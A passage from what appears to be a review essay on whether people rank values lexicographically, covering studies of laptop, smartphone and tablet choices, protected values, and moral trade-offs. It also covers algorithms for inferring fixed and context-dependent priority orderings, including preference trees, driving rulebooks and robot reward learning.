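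The evidence from choices between gambles is therefore mostly against priority orderings, but studies of product choices have been more favorable. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 imaginary laptops from 1 to 100. The laptops varied in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. Kohli and Jedidi fitted a set of trade-off weights and four kinds of priority ordering to each student's ratings, then counted how many pairs of laptops each model put in the same order as the student did.

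The strict ordering did worst, putting about 88 per cent of pairs in the right order on average, against 95 per cent for weights. A version that let students treat some levels of a feature as equal reached 92 per cent. Of the 28 students Kohli and Jedidi assigned to this version, 79 per cent treated Dell and Compaq as interchangeable, and 61 per cent treated 64 and 96 megabytes of memory as equal. The memory result looks like a case of a value no longer mattering once there is enough of it.

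Another version ranked levels of features instead of whole features. One student put every Dell above every other laptop, then went by price, and only then preferred a Compaq to an unbranded machine. Brand came both before and after price in this ordering, so neither feature as a whole ranked above the other.

Kohli and Jedidi concluded that two-thirds of the students used some kind of priority ordering and that one in five used the strict kind. But they classified a student as using weights only if weights fitted significantly better than the most flexible priority ordering, so students whose data couldn't distinguish the two models counted as having a priority ordering. A priority ordering therefore describes the choices of these two-thirds adequately, but many of them may have been using weights. When Kohli and Jedidi left out each laptop in turn and predicted how these 46 students would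 compare it with the rest, both models got about 89 per cent of pairs right.

Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, noted that a model with unrestricted weights can reproduce a ranking. For three features that a product either has or lacks, weights of 4, 2 and 1 always favour a product with the top feature over one without it, since 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. A good fit for such a model therefore isn't evidence that people trade features off. For a sharper comparison, they also fitted a model in which no weight could be more than four times any other. A person with weights like these would give up an important feature for enough of the lesser ones.

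They tested the models on 339 students who ranked smartphones and later ranked eight new ones in two sets of four. They also reanalysed 201 people's ratings of computers from an earlier study. The priority orderings in this comparison ranked levels of features, like the ordering of the student who put Dells first.

| Choices predicted | Priority ordering | Unrestricted weights | Restricted weights |
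|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops, 46 students (Kohli and Jedidi) | about 89% of pairs | about 89% | not tested |
| Smartphones, 339 students (Yee and colleagues) | 74.5% | 74.3% | about 5 points below the priority ordering |
| Computers, 201 people (Yee and colleagues) | 79.0% | 82.7% | 66.4% |

The priority ordering predicted better than restricted weights for 56 per cent of the smartphone group and worse for 43 per cent. In the computer group, it did better for 58 per cent and worse for 25 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. Unrestricted weights did as well as the priority ordering on pairs of smartphones and clearly better on pairs of computers. However, the priority ordering correctly predicted the favourite out of four smartphones more often (60 per cent of the time against 55).

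For many people, then, some features matter so much that nothing else on offer makes up for them. In the smartphone choices, the most common such feature was a price of $499. About half the students used it as one of their first three criteria, mostly to reject phones. But a student who rejects every $499 phone in the set may still be willing to trade off every feature against the others. A good enough phone at that price might have changed their mind, but the set didn't include one.

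Which model does better also depends on how researchers ask people to choose. Some students ranked all 32 smartphones, while others first picked out the phones they would consider and ranked only those. The priority ordering beat restricted weights for 62 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. Ranking all the phones took more than twice as long when students couldn't sort them first, and people may simplify more when a task is tedious. However, the full rankings also gave the models more pairs to learn from, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

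More recent work on products also favours priority orderings. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019), in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, developed a new method for finding a person's ranking and applied it to choices between electronic tablets. The rankings fitted and predicted the choices substantially better than a standard logit model, which uses weights. They also did substantially better than rankings found by an older method, so priority orderings may sometimes perform poorly because the search method missed a better ranking.

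Both 2007 studies support the claim that a ranking that allows some indifference predicts many people's choices between products about as well as weights do. This is weaker than the claim Hüyük and colleagues cite them for, that people use lexicographic reasoning.

The models often predict the same choice, so many choices can't show which model a person follows. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* examines a rule in which people consider only the feature on which the two options differ most. If one job pays far more and the other has a slightly shorter commute, this rule picks the better-paid job, as would most ways of weighting pay and commute. The rule has no fixed ranking of features, because whichever one differs most comes first. But an observer who saw only pairs of jobs with very different salaries might conclude that the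 person ranks pay above everything else.

### Protected values

People may be more willing to rank moral values than the features of a laptop. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, note a common intuition that some things should not be for sale and that some trade-offs are taboo. They go further and argue that even in ordinary choices, people have no single scale on which they could compare everything they care about.

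Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two job candidates. One has a stronger publication record, with an h-index (a measure based on citations) of 62 against 40. The other has better teaching ratings, 7 out of 10 against 4. Walasek and Brown hold that there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, so the selectors have to decide which value to go by, and their decision may depend on their goals, motivations or current state. If that is right, people need rules that avoid trade-offs, such as priority orderings, and those orderings could change from one occasion to the next. Walasek and Brown accept that it is hard to prove that a common scale doesn't exist, but argue that its absence would make many puzzling findings less surprising.

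Psychologists call values "protected" when people say they would not trade them off for any benefit. For example, someone might say that no gain could justify letting a species die out. Taken literally, this puts the protected value above all others in a priority ordering with no threshold.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested whether people who called a value absolute meant it. These people would often accept a trade-off if the harm was small enough or unlikely enough. Asking them to think of cases where the benefit would be great enough to justify the harm also made them less likely to insist that the value was absolute.

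These people may have been weighing values all along, with a very large weight on the protected value, and said "never" because they had not thought of a tempting case. Or they may rank the value first but treat a tiny risk to it as no risk at all, which would be a threshold. Both explanations fit accepting a trade-off because the harm is tiny, but only the first fits accepting one because the benefit is enormous, so the answers to the counterexamples count more heavily against a true priority ordering. In either case, a person's statement that a value comes first does not establish that it does.

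### Compromise in moral dilemmas

In the standard trolley problem, a person either sacrifices one life to save five or doesn't, so both answers are consistent with ranking one value first. *A Moral Trade-off System Produces Intuitive Judgments That Are Rational and Coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) uses a dilemma that allows answers in between. Participants judged how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice in a war to save a larger number of soldiers, and the number of civilian deaths needed to save each soldier varied between versions.

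People who follow a priority ordering should sacrifice no civilians if they rank sparing civilians first, or as many as the scenario allows if they rank saving the most lives first. Guzmán and colleagues found that people often sacrificed some civilians but not all. Their judgements also changed with how much had to be sacrificed to save lives, and were consistent enough across versions of the scenario to fit the economist's model of a person who always picks the best available option.

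The consistency is compatible with a priority ordering, since someone who always refuses to sacrifice civilians is also consistent. The compromises are evidence against one, although a ranking with a cut-off could produce them too. A person might, for example, want to save at least a thousand soldiers first, and then spare as many civilians as possible. That person would keep saving a thousand soldiers even as more civilians died for it, until saving that many became impossible. If people instead save fewer soldiers as more civilians die for each one saved, they are trading one value against the other. These are judgements about an imaginary war, and people might act differently in a real one.

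### Values that need a reminder

All these studies presented people with the relevant features or values. In ordinary life, a value can also have no effect because the person choosing doesn't think of it, as when the ringing phone distracted the carer. Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated Decision Making*, tested this with environmental values. Bringing these values to mind made people more likely to choose environmentally friendly products, but only if they regarded the values as central to who they were. Without the reminder, caring about the environment had much less influence on what these people chose.

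If this is right, a value's effect on a person's choices may not match its importance to them, even when the options clearly differ on that value. An observer who saw only choices made without a reminder would rank the environment too low, while one who saw only choices made with a reminder might rank it too high to predict what the person buys on an ordinary shopping trip. This evidence calls for some caution because many findings from that period about the effects of subtle reminders have not replicated.

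People may also rank their values differently from one issue to the next. Seligman and Katz (1996), in *The Dynamics of Value Systems*, argued against the usual assumption that each person has a single value system. They asked people to rank values as general guiding principles in their lives, and then again with a particular issue in mind, such as abortion. The two rankings differed, and the ranking made for the issue was more closely related to people's views on it.

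This looks like direct evidence for conditional orderings, but people may have understood the second question differently. Suppose someone ranks a world at peace near the top in general and near the bottom when thinking about abortion. They might mean that peace gives way to other values on this issue, but more likely they mean that peace is irrelevant to it, in which case the value is inert and its rank need not have changed. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to find a case where a policy on abortion did affect peace and see which value the person followed.

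## How can a fixed ordering be worked out from choices between known values?

Suppose someone follows a fixed priority ordering, and an observer knows which values are in it and which option is better on each, but not how the values are ranked. Crossing out orderings one by one worked for the carer's three values, but ten values have 3,628,800 orderings and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so this method soon becomes impractical.

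### The greedy algorithm

A faster method builds the ordering from the top down. Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (2010), credit it to a 2007 paper by Dombi, Imreh and Vincze. It is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes the best pick available at each step and never goes back. Say that a choice *contradicts* a value if the person took the option that is worse on that value. The steps are then:

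1. Find a value that none of the remaining choices contradicts, and give it the highest free rank.
2. Discard the choices that this value settles, which are those where the options differ on it.
3. Repeat with the remaining values and choices.
4. If every remaining value has a choice that contradicts it, stop, because no fixed ordering fits.

In this example, the carer has a fourth value, the patient's comfort (C), and makes four choices. The first two are the ordinary morning and the fire. In the third, the patient wants to wear a thin summer dress on a chilly day, and the carer lets her. In the fourth, the carer spends five minutes warming the towels before the patient's bath. A plus means the chosen option is better on that value, a minus means it is worse, and a zero means the options tie.

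| Choice | S | A | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dresses herself | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Carer dresses her in the fire | + | − | 0 | + |
| She wears the summer dress | 0 | + | − | 0 |
| Carer warms the towels | 0 | 0 | + | − |

Safety is the only column without a minus, so it goes first, and we cross out the fire. That removes the only minus under autonomy, so autonomy goes second, and it decides the ordinary morning and the summer dress. The only choice left is the one about the towels, which shows that comfort goes third and saving time last, so the ordering is S>A>C>T.

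Only one value was available in each round, so no other ordering fits. If two had been available in any round, at least two orderings would fit. For example, deleting the fire row from the table leaves both safety and autonomy without a minus. An algorithm that checks the columns from left to right will still put safety first, although nothing in the remaining choices supports that rank.

In *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings* (2009), Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues call this kind of pick "completely uninformative" and suggest not picking a value on which the options always tie. But that would put safety last, which is just as arbitrary. Recording every value that was available in each round is better, because the output then shows which ranks the choices determine.

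The algorithm is also quick. With ten values, it makes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 checks per choice, or 55,000 for a thousand choices.

### When no fixed ordering fits

If we add the short-staffed morning, when the carer dressed the patient to save time, safety still goes first and settles the choice in the fire. But autonomy now has a minus from that morning, comfort has one from the summer dress, and saving time has two minuses. No value can go second, so the algorithm stops.

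If the algorithm fails, no ordering fits all the choices, even though the algorithm never reconsiders its picks. Suppose some ordering does fit, and we move to the top a value that no choice contradicts. The new ordering correctly predicts the choices that this value settles, and its predictions for the choices on which the value ties are unchanged. The new ordering therefore fits too, so an early pick can't rule out a solution.

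The cause can't be identified from the failure alone. The carer may have a conditional ordering, like the buyer in an example from Booth and colleagues who prefers yellow laptops to black ones but black desktops to yellow ones. The carer may also have made a mistake, or followed a value missing from the list, such as feeding the other residents.

An unnoticed threshold has the same effect. Suppose we add the china cup to the original four choices, and the observer records the plastic beaker as safer. Safety then has a minus like every other value, so the algorithm fails in the first round. If the observer treats the two cups as equally safe, as the carer does, the algorithm finds S>A>C>T again. So the observer has to know which differences the carer ignores as well as which values the carer holds.

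### How many questions it takes

An observer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for informative choices. A question with two options splits the remaining orderings into two groups, and in the worst case the true ordering is in the larger one, so the best question splits them in half. Since $n$ values have $n!$ orderings, no method can guarantee finding the true ordering in fewer than $\log_2(n!)$ questions. For ten values this is 21.8, so at least 22 questions are needed.

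Booth and colleagues report that Dombi, Imreh and Vincze established $\log_2(n!)$ as the number of questions needed to learn a fixed ordering of $n$ values, and they describe a method that comes close to that number. With four values, the first question offers one option that is better on safety and autonomy and another that is better on comfort and saving time. If the carer chooses the first option, the top value must be safety or autonomy, and a second question compares those two. Finding the next value among the remaining three takes up to two more questions, and ordering the last pair takes one more, for a total of at most five.

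For ten values, searching rank by rank in this way can take 25 questions, because the number of questions at each rank has to be rounded up. Merge insertion, which sorts a list by comparing two items at a time, needs at most 22.

Nine choices are enough to order ten values if each sets a different value against the one ranked just below it, with the others tied. The ordinary morning and the fire were two such choices, and they were enough to order the carer's original three values. But the observer can't know in advance which values are neighbours, so they would need luck to manage with only nine.

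An observer who can't ask questions must learn from the choices they happen to see. For choices drawn at random, Schmitt and Martignon (2006) proved in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that the number needed to predict nearly as well as the best possible ordering grows only in proportion to the number of values. This applies only to predicting further choices from the same source, so seeing choices made on ordinary mornings would help the observer predict choices on other ordinary mornings, but not those made during the fire.

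### Choices that contain mistakes

A single mistaken choice can make the greedy algorithm fail, so with real data it makes sense to look for the ordering that mispredicts the fewest choices. Schmitt and Martignon proved that this problem is NP-complete when each option either has or lacks each feature. Unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

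Their proof uses a pattern of choices that we can illustrate with the carer. Suppose the carer takes the quicker option when only one of the patient's comfort, privacy or wish for company favours the slower one. But the carer takes the slower option when comfort and privacy both favour it, and when privacy and company both do. Ranking time first gets the last two choices wrong, while ranking privacy above time, and time above the other two, gets only one wrong.

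In general, each value we move above time adds one error, and each pair that beat time needs at least one of its members above time. The task is to move as few values as possible. This is equivalent to vertex cover, a well-known hard problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link.

The carer in this example may have weighed the values consistently. If time has a weight of 3 and the other values each have a weight of 2, time outweighs any one of them but not two together. So choices that are hard to fit to an ordering need not be mistakes.

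Finding a good approximation is hard too. Schmitt and Martignon showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to keep errors within any fixed multiple of the minimum. They also studied a tolerant version of the greedy algorithm, which picks the value that the fewest remaining choices contradict. With $n$ values, it makes at most $n$ times the minimum number of errors, so it finds a perfect ordering if there is one.

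This version can go badly wrong because it counts only the choices that a value gets wrong and ignores those it gets right. In one example with six choices and six values, one value gets four choices right and two wrong, so putting it first gives two errors. But each of the other values gets at most one choice wrong, so the algorithm ranks all of them above it and gets all six choices wrong.

None of this matters much for a short list of values, because a computer can try all 3.6 million orderings of ten values. A bigger problem is that mistaken choices do the most damage to the ranking of values that rarely determine a choice. Suppose the carer makes a mistake one time in ten, and the observer sees a thousand ordinary mornings and one fire. The observer can be confident that autonomy ranks above saving time, because about 900 choices support that order. But only the fire shows whether safety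 ranks above autonomy, so if the carer makes mistakes there as often as elsewhere, the observer has a one in ten chance of getting that order wrong.

### Searching at random

Longer lists need a shortcut. For the tablet study described earlier, Kohli and colleagues had to rank 20 features, such as "costs at most $299" or "is an iPad", for each of 137 people. They gave each feature $j$ a score $v_j$, and used the scores to generate orderings at random. To generate one, a computer adds a random number to every score and sorts the features by the result. The probability that the ordering gets a particular choice right is

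$$\frac{\sum_{j \in F} e^{v_j}}{\sum_{j \in F} e^{v_j} + \sum_{j \in G} e^{v_j}}$$

where $F$ contains the features that only the chosen tablet has and $G$ those that only the rejected tablet has. Kohli and colleagues found the scores that made a person's choices most probable, which a computer can do quickly. They then generated 1,000 orderings for that person and kept the one that got the most choices right.

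Each person chose one of three tablets on 15 occasions, which gave 30 comparisons between a chosen and a rejected tablet. On comparisons that Kohli and colleagues held back, the method was right 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for the greedy algorithm and 76.4 per cent for a model with trade-off weights. Sorting the features by score, with no random search, gave 80.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from the scores.

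The inferred orderings matched 94.7 per cent of the comparisons used to find them, and for 39 per cent of people they matched every one. The drop to 81.8 per cent on new comparisons suggests that some of this fit was luck. With 20 features and only 30 comparisons, an ordering can match all of a person's choices without being the one they followed.

### Voting among orderings

When several orderings are consistent with the observed choices, an observer can predict what the person will do next by taking a vote among a collection of them. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues proposed this method in 2008, and in their experiments it predicted better than earlier methods that relied on a single best guess.

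Voting works less well for a value that has not affected any of the observed choices. Three orderings are consistent with the carer's choices on ordinary mornings, and only S>A>T predicts that the carer will get the patient out of the fire. Waiting therefore wins the vote two to one, but that majority only reflects how many ways the values can be arranged.

The close vote at least shows that the prediction is uncertain, which a single best guess would not. Yaman and colleagues also used an extra assumption to rule out some orderings, and found that this helped when data were scarce. Assuming that safety comes first would correct the prediction about the fire, but the observer would need a source for that assumption other than the mornings.

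### Learning from chosen items alone

Sometimes the observer knows what people chose but not what they turned down. A carmaker's sales records, for example, list the cars it sold but not the other cars buyers considered. Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, assume that buyers can configure a product as they like, and that the higher an item stands in their ordering, the more likely they are to buy it. The best ordering is then the one that ranks the sold items highest on average.

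When every attribute has two versions, the observer can find this ordering by counting. Suppose 90 per cent of the cars sold have air conditioning, 70 per cent have a diesel engine and 55 per cent have metallic paint. The best ordering puts air conditioning first, the engine second and paint third. There are eight possible cars, and lacking the preferred version of the first attribute moves a car down four places in the list, the second two places and the third one. The cars sold therefore rank highest on average when the version buyers choose most often is at the top.

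The best fixed ordering is still easy to find when buyers are inconsistent. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) proved in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* that a computer can find it in polynomial time, even when attributes have more than two versions. They also showed that the number of sales needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the logarithm of the number of attributes. This is partly because their measure gives little weight to mistakes about low-ranked attributes, which move a car only a few places in the ranking.

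The 2018 paper tested the approach on 27,088 cars sold by Renault, each described by 48 attributes. A program went through each car's attributes in random order and recommended a version of each one, given those already fixed. Its recommendations matched the buyer's choices 78.2 to 88.0 per cent of the time. The program used orderings that could change with the attributes already fixed. This test couldn't check the ranks in a single fixed ordering, because the program would recommend the more popular version of every attribute however the attributes were ranked.

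Counting also depends on the chooser having had real alternatives. Nearly every action in the carer's record would be safe, because nearly every option in a well-run home is safe. The method would therefore rank safety at the top, which is correct for this carer. But if the home owned only white plates, the method would rank white plates at least as high.

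## How can an ordering that changes with context be learned?

No fixed ordering fits the carer's choices once they include the short-staffed morning, when the carer dressed the patient to save time. A conditional ordering fits them if it ranks autonomy above saving time when the unit is fully staffed and below it when a colleague is missing. To learn such an ordering, an observer has to work out which features of the context change the ranking and what the ranking is in each context.

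### Preference trees

Booth and colleagues represent a conditional ordering as a lexicographic preference tree. Each node holds one attribute and the version of it that the person prefers. The most important attribute is at the top. Below it, the tree may split into one branch for each version of that attribute, and the remaining attributes can be ordered differently on each branch.

Their example is a computer buyer who wants a laptop rather than a desktop above all else. The rest of her ordering depends on which type of computer she is looking at:

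| Rank | Between two laptops | Between two desktops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | yellow over black | DVD writer over DVD reader |
| 3 | DVD writer over DVD reader | black over yellow |

She puts colour second for laptops because she doesn't want to turn up at meetings with the usual black one.

To compare two computers, we start at the top of the tree and move down until we reach an attribute on which they differ. If one is a laptop and the other a desktop, we stop at the top node, which is type. If both are desktops, one yellow with a writer and the other black with a reader, we follow the desktop branch to the drive. The yellow one ranks higher because it has a writer, even though she prefers black desktops.

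The two computers are always on the same branch, because the comparison stops as soon as they differ. The context is the same whichever option the person chooses, so we can put it at the top of the tree as an attribute on which the two options always agree. It only determines which branch applies. In the carer's tree, the top node is whether the unit is fully staffed. One branch below it ranks autonomy above saving time, and the other reverses that order.

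Between the buyer's branches, colour and drive swap ranks, and the colour she likes also changes. For the carer, only the ranks change, because a safer option is better on safety in every context.

### Learning a tree from choices

The greedy algorithm for fixed orderings needs only one change. After it places an attribute and discards the choices that attribute settles, it can group the remaining choices by the version of the attribute that both options share, then continue separately on each group.

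Booth and colleagues run it on five of the buyer's choices:

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| yellow laptop, writer | black laptop, writer |
| yellow laptop, writer | yellow laptop, reader |
| yellow desktop, writer | black desktop, reader |
| black desktop, reader | yellow desktop, reader |
| black desktop, writer | yellow desktop, reader |

Each choice is between two computers of the same type, so the algorithm can put type at the top without contradicting any of them. Doing this would be pointless in a fixed ordering, but here it separates the laptops from the desktops. On the laptop branch, the algorithm places colour and then the drive. On the desktop branch, it places the drive first, because the buyer took the yellow computer once and the black one twice, which rules out starting with colour. The drive settles two of the three choices, and the remaining one shows that she prefers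 black, so the algorithm recovers the buyer's tree exactly.

The choices support less of this tree than the match suggests. None of them is between a laptop and a desktop, so the preference for laptops is a guess. None is between a yellow laptop with a reader and a black one with a writer either, so colour ranks above the drive for laptops only because the algorithm happened to check colour first.

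The five choices also fit a tree with the drive at the top. In that tree the buyer always wants a writer, prefers yellow when both computers have one, and prefers black when neither does. The type of computer comes last and doesn't affect her other preferences. So the choices don't show which feature changes her taste in colour. Asking her to choose between a yellow desktop and a black one, both with writers, would distinguish the two trees.

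The carer's choices raise the same problem. Suppose the unit was fully staffed for the ordinary morning, the fire, the summer dress and the warm towels. The choices in that branch give the order S>A>C>T, as before. The short-staffed branch contains a single choice, which shows only that saving time ranks above autonomy there. Twelve of the 24 possible orders of the four values fit that choice.

Suppose there is water on the floor one short-staffed morning, and the carer can either stop to mop it up or hurry the patient past. Only 4 of the 12 orderings put safety above saving time, because all the evidence that this carer puts safety first is on the other branch. The observer could reasonably assume that the ranking stays the same except where the choices show a change, but nothing the carer did on short-staffed mornings supports that assumption.

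### The cost of allowing for context

With ten values, an observer who can ask questions needs about 22 to find a fixed ordering. For a tree in which every value can affect the ranks of those below it, Booth and colleagues give the worst case for $n$ yes/no attributes as

$$g(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 2^k \log_2(n-k)$$

A full tree has $2^k$ nodes $k$ levels below the top. At each of those nodes, $n-k$ attributes are left, and finding the most important one takes $\log_2(n-k)$ questions. For ten attributes, the total is about 747 questions. More than 450 of them determine the order of the last three attributes on each branch, an order that will seldom matter. If the observer also has to find out which version of each attribute the person prefers, and this can vary between branches, the total rises to about 1,770.

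The observer needs far fewer questions if only a few known features can change the ranking. If staffing is the only such feature, the observer must learn two orderings of ten values, which takes about 44 questions. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number, so five features in total would take about 700.

An observer who can't ask questions faces a similar increase. Statisticians measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of comparisons that the model could fit whatever the person's answers. More flexible models generally need more data. For ten yes/no attributes, the dimension is 10 for a fixed ordering and 1,023 for trees in which the preferred versions can vary. Booth and colleagues call this result "rather negative" but note that decision trees, a standard tool in machine learning, are about as flexible and have worked very well in practice.

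Finding *some* tree that fits is still quick. The algorithm builds only the branches that the choices reach, so the tree never has more branches than there are choices. With 30 attributes, a full tree has about a billion nodes, but a thousand choices produce at most 1,000 branches of 30 nodes each. As with fixed orderings, the algorithm never has to undo a pick.

The exception is when the observer doesn't know which colour the buyer likes, but does know that it is the same for laptops and desktops. The algorithm might then choose yellow while building one branch, when the other branch only works with black. Booth and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is NP-complete. This difficulty doesn't arise for values such as safety, where the observer knows which direction is better. But finding the tree that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-complete for every kind of tree they studied.

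Bräuning and Hüllermeier (2016), in *Learning Conditional Lexicographic Preference Trees*, built a program that tolerates mistakes by picking the attribute that best fits the remaining comparisons. On ten standard data sets, they compared it with a program that learns a fixed ordering, scoring each program by the proportion of pairs it put in the right order among cases kept out of the fitting. The two programs did about equally well on many data sets, such as 0.920 against 0.923 for credit approvals. Their program did far better on a few, such as 0.795 against 0.578 at ranking people by whether they earned more than $50,000.

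This shows that trees can predict new cases better than fixed orderings when no fixed ordering fits the data well. However, none of these examples involved a person choosing between options. Part of the gain may also have come from the program's ability to treat two attributes as one.

### Judgements about driving

Research on self-driving cars provides a test closer to human values. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed using a *rulebook*, a set of rules with priorities among them, to describe how a car should behave. Each rule has a measure of how badly a drive violates it, such as the time spent above the speed limit. The priorities can leave some pairs of rules unranked. If they rank all the rules from first to last, the rulebook is a priority ordering.

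*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) collects 19 rules, which people could prioritise in more than $10^{35}$ ways. To make this manageable, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. They expect the right ranking to depend on context. For an ambulance on duty, for example, making progress may rank above staying on the correct side of the road.

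They compared their rankings with human judgements from a data set called Reasonable Crowd. It covers 92 traffic scenarios, each with several paths that the car could take, and annotators said which of two paths they preferred. From these answers Chang and colleagues estimated the consensus on each pair. The data allowed them to test five of their groups, which they ranked as follows:

1. safety-critical rules
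2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping clear of others
4. social interpretability, meaning that other road users can tell what the car is doing
5. precautionary measures against possible future risks

This single ordering agreed with the consensus on 80.9 per cent of pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning model, reached 82.3 per cent after being trained on the data. When Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the best ordering of the other four groups in each scenario, agreement rose to 85.97 per cent.

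In one scenario, several pedestrians come close to the car, and the single ordering favours swerving or changing lanes to keep clear of them. But most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the best ordering for this scenario puts social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules.

Chang and colleagues take the overall gain to confirm that people's priorities depend on context. But they chose each scenario's ordering to fit the same judgements they scored it on, and report no test on judgements kept out of the fitting. They did use such a test when tuning the rules' numerical settings, which raised agreement to 81.8 per cent.

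Without a test of this kind, some gain was almost certain. The original ordering was always an option, so agreement couldn't fall, and any of the other 23 orderings might fit better by luck. Suppose three pairs in a scenario depend on whether clearance outranks predictability, and the consensus on each is as random as a coin toss. An ordering fixed in advance would match half of them on average. Picking whichever ordering fits better after seeing the answers would raise that average to three quarters by chance alone.

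The result is more useful as an upper limit. Chang and colleagues tried every possible ordering of the four groups and couldn't get above 85.97 per cent agreement. So with these rules, and safety-critical rules always first, changes in ranking between scenarios can explain at most about 5 of the 19 percentage points of disagreement. Some of the rest comes from differences between people, since the median annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84 per cent of the time. The consensus also pools annotators who may hold different orderings, and this pooling can look like an effect of context.

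A stronger test would be to fit an ordering to some of the pairs in a scenario and use it to predict the others. An observer still could not predict judgements in a 93rd scenario, for which there is no ordering, without connecting the orderings to features that scenarios share, as the branches of a tree do.

The pedestrian case may not involve a change of ranking. The pedestrians had come too close to the car, rather than the reverse, and the annotators seem to have cared about who was responsible. Chang and colleagues suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause. Censi and colleagues had already done this for collisions, with one rule for those where the car is at fault and a lower-ranked rule for those where it isn't. If we split the clearance rule in the same way and rank predictability between the two parts, a single ordering would have the car keep its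 distance from pedestrians and also hold its course when they walk up to it. This is the finer description of values that could defend a fixed ranking against Dancy's and Kagan's objections, and in this case it leads to a prediction that could be tested in other scenarios.

### Does context change the priority or the relevance?

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that people's preferences usually stay the same across contexts, while how much each feature of the situation matters changes. In its example, a robot arm working in a kitchen can pass right over the stove when it is off but should keep its distance when it is hot. The person values safety over efficiency in both cases, but distance from the stove affects safety only when the stove is hot.

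They build this into the reward function using what they call *calibrated features*. Let $\phi_i(s)$ be a feature of the state $s$, such as the distance to the stove. The calibrated feature $\phi'_i$ adjusts its value according to the rest of the state, so that with the stove off, two steps away and ten steps away get the same score. In its linear form, the reward is then

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s), s\big)$$

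The trade-off weights $\theta_i$ are the same in every context, and a separate adjustment changes with the context. We made a similar adjustment when we multiplied the carer's weight on autonomy by 1 if the patient was lucid and by 0 if she was delirious. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues learn the adjustment from data and allow any value between 0 and 1.

Ordinary choices can't separate a context's adjustment to a feature from the weight the person gives that feature. The choices look the same whether the feature counts for half as much in that context or the person cares half as much about it. So the method adds *contextual feature queries*, which show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, with "no difference" as a possible answer. For example, a query about distance from the laptop might compare a robot holding an empty mug near the laptop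 with one holding a full mug.

This kind of question could distinguish between mornings that look identical in a record of choices because the carer dressed the patient on both, once when she was delirious and once when the unit was short-staffed. Suppose the carer dressed her on one occasion and let her dress herself on another, and we ask the carer on which occasion they better respected her autonomy. If she was delirious on both, the carer should say that there was no difference, because autonomy was not relevant on either. If the unit was short-staffed on both, the carer should say that letting her dress herself respected it better, because autonomy was still relevant even though saving time had become more important.

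Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and two facts about the context, such as the stove's heat and the cup's fullness, determined how much the features mattered. The researchers did not specify in advance which parts of the state these were. A program answered the queries in place of a person. After 100 or 300 queries to learn the features, the method needed about a tenth as many ordinary preference queries as rival methods to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten preference queries, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

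These simulations show that the method is efficient if, as its designers assume, people's preferences can be described by a weighted sum of calibrated features, with the same weights in every context. They provide no evidence that real preferences have this form, because the simulated person's reward was defined that way.

In the simulations, the method also sometimes failed to learn when a feature doesn't matter, such as distance from the stove when the stove is off or distance from the laptop when the cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute this to choosing the situations at random, which left too few queries about those cases.

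They then asked 12 people to teach the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove. Each participant answered 100 queries per feature, then rated the original feature and versions trained on 25, 50 and all 100 of their answers, without being told which was which. All three trained versions got higher ratings than the original. Ratings rose between 25 and 50 answers, then levelled off. For distance from a person, six of the 12 participants shared roughly the same preference, and the other six described five different variations.

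So people can teach a robot how context affects a feature, and one person's answers may not suit another. But participants taught each feature separately and never traded one off against another, so the study doesn't test the main claim, that trade-offs stay the same across contexts.

Some choices could also distinguish a conditional ordering from a change of relevance. One example is the carer's choice in the earlier case of a short-staffed morning when the patient can dress herself as fast as the carer can dress her.

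### Norms that switch on and off

Inverse reinforcement learning can allow for context too. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues give each social norm its own reward function. A neural network takes the state and the context as input and gives each norm an activation score, and the scores add up to one. The agent maximises either the average of the reward functions, weighted by these scores, or only the one with the highest score. The method learns the reward functions and the scores together by searching for those that make an expert's behaviour most probable.

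In one simulation, a robot waiter crosses a room of 15 by 15 squares to reach the kitchen. If any guests want a drink or snack, it should go to the nearest one who does. Otherwise it should head for the kitchen and keep out of everyone's way. Guo and colleagues generated 500 expert journeys, and by the end of training the robot behaved much like the expert.

In a harder task, a car carries supplies behind a marathon runner and should pull in at a supply point only if the runner stops there. With five supply points, the method learned to help when needed and seldom got in the way. Bayesian IRL, an older method, was worse at helping when given the same 500 journeys.

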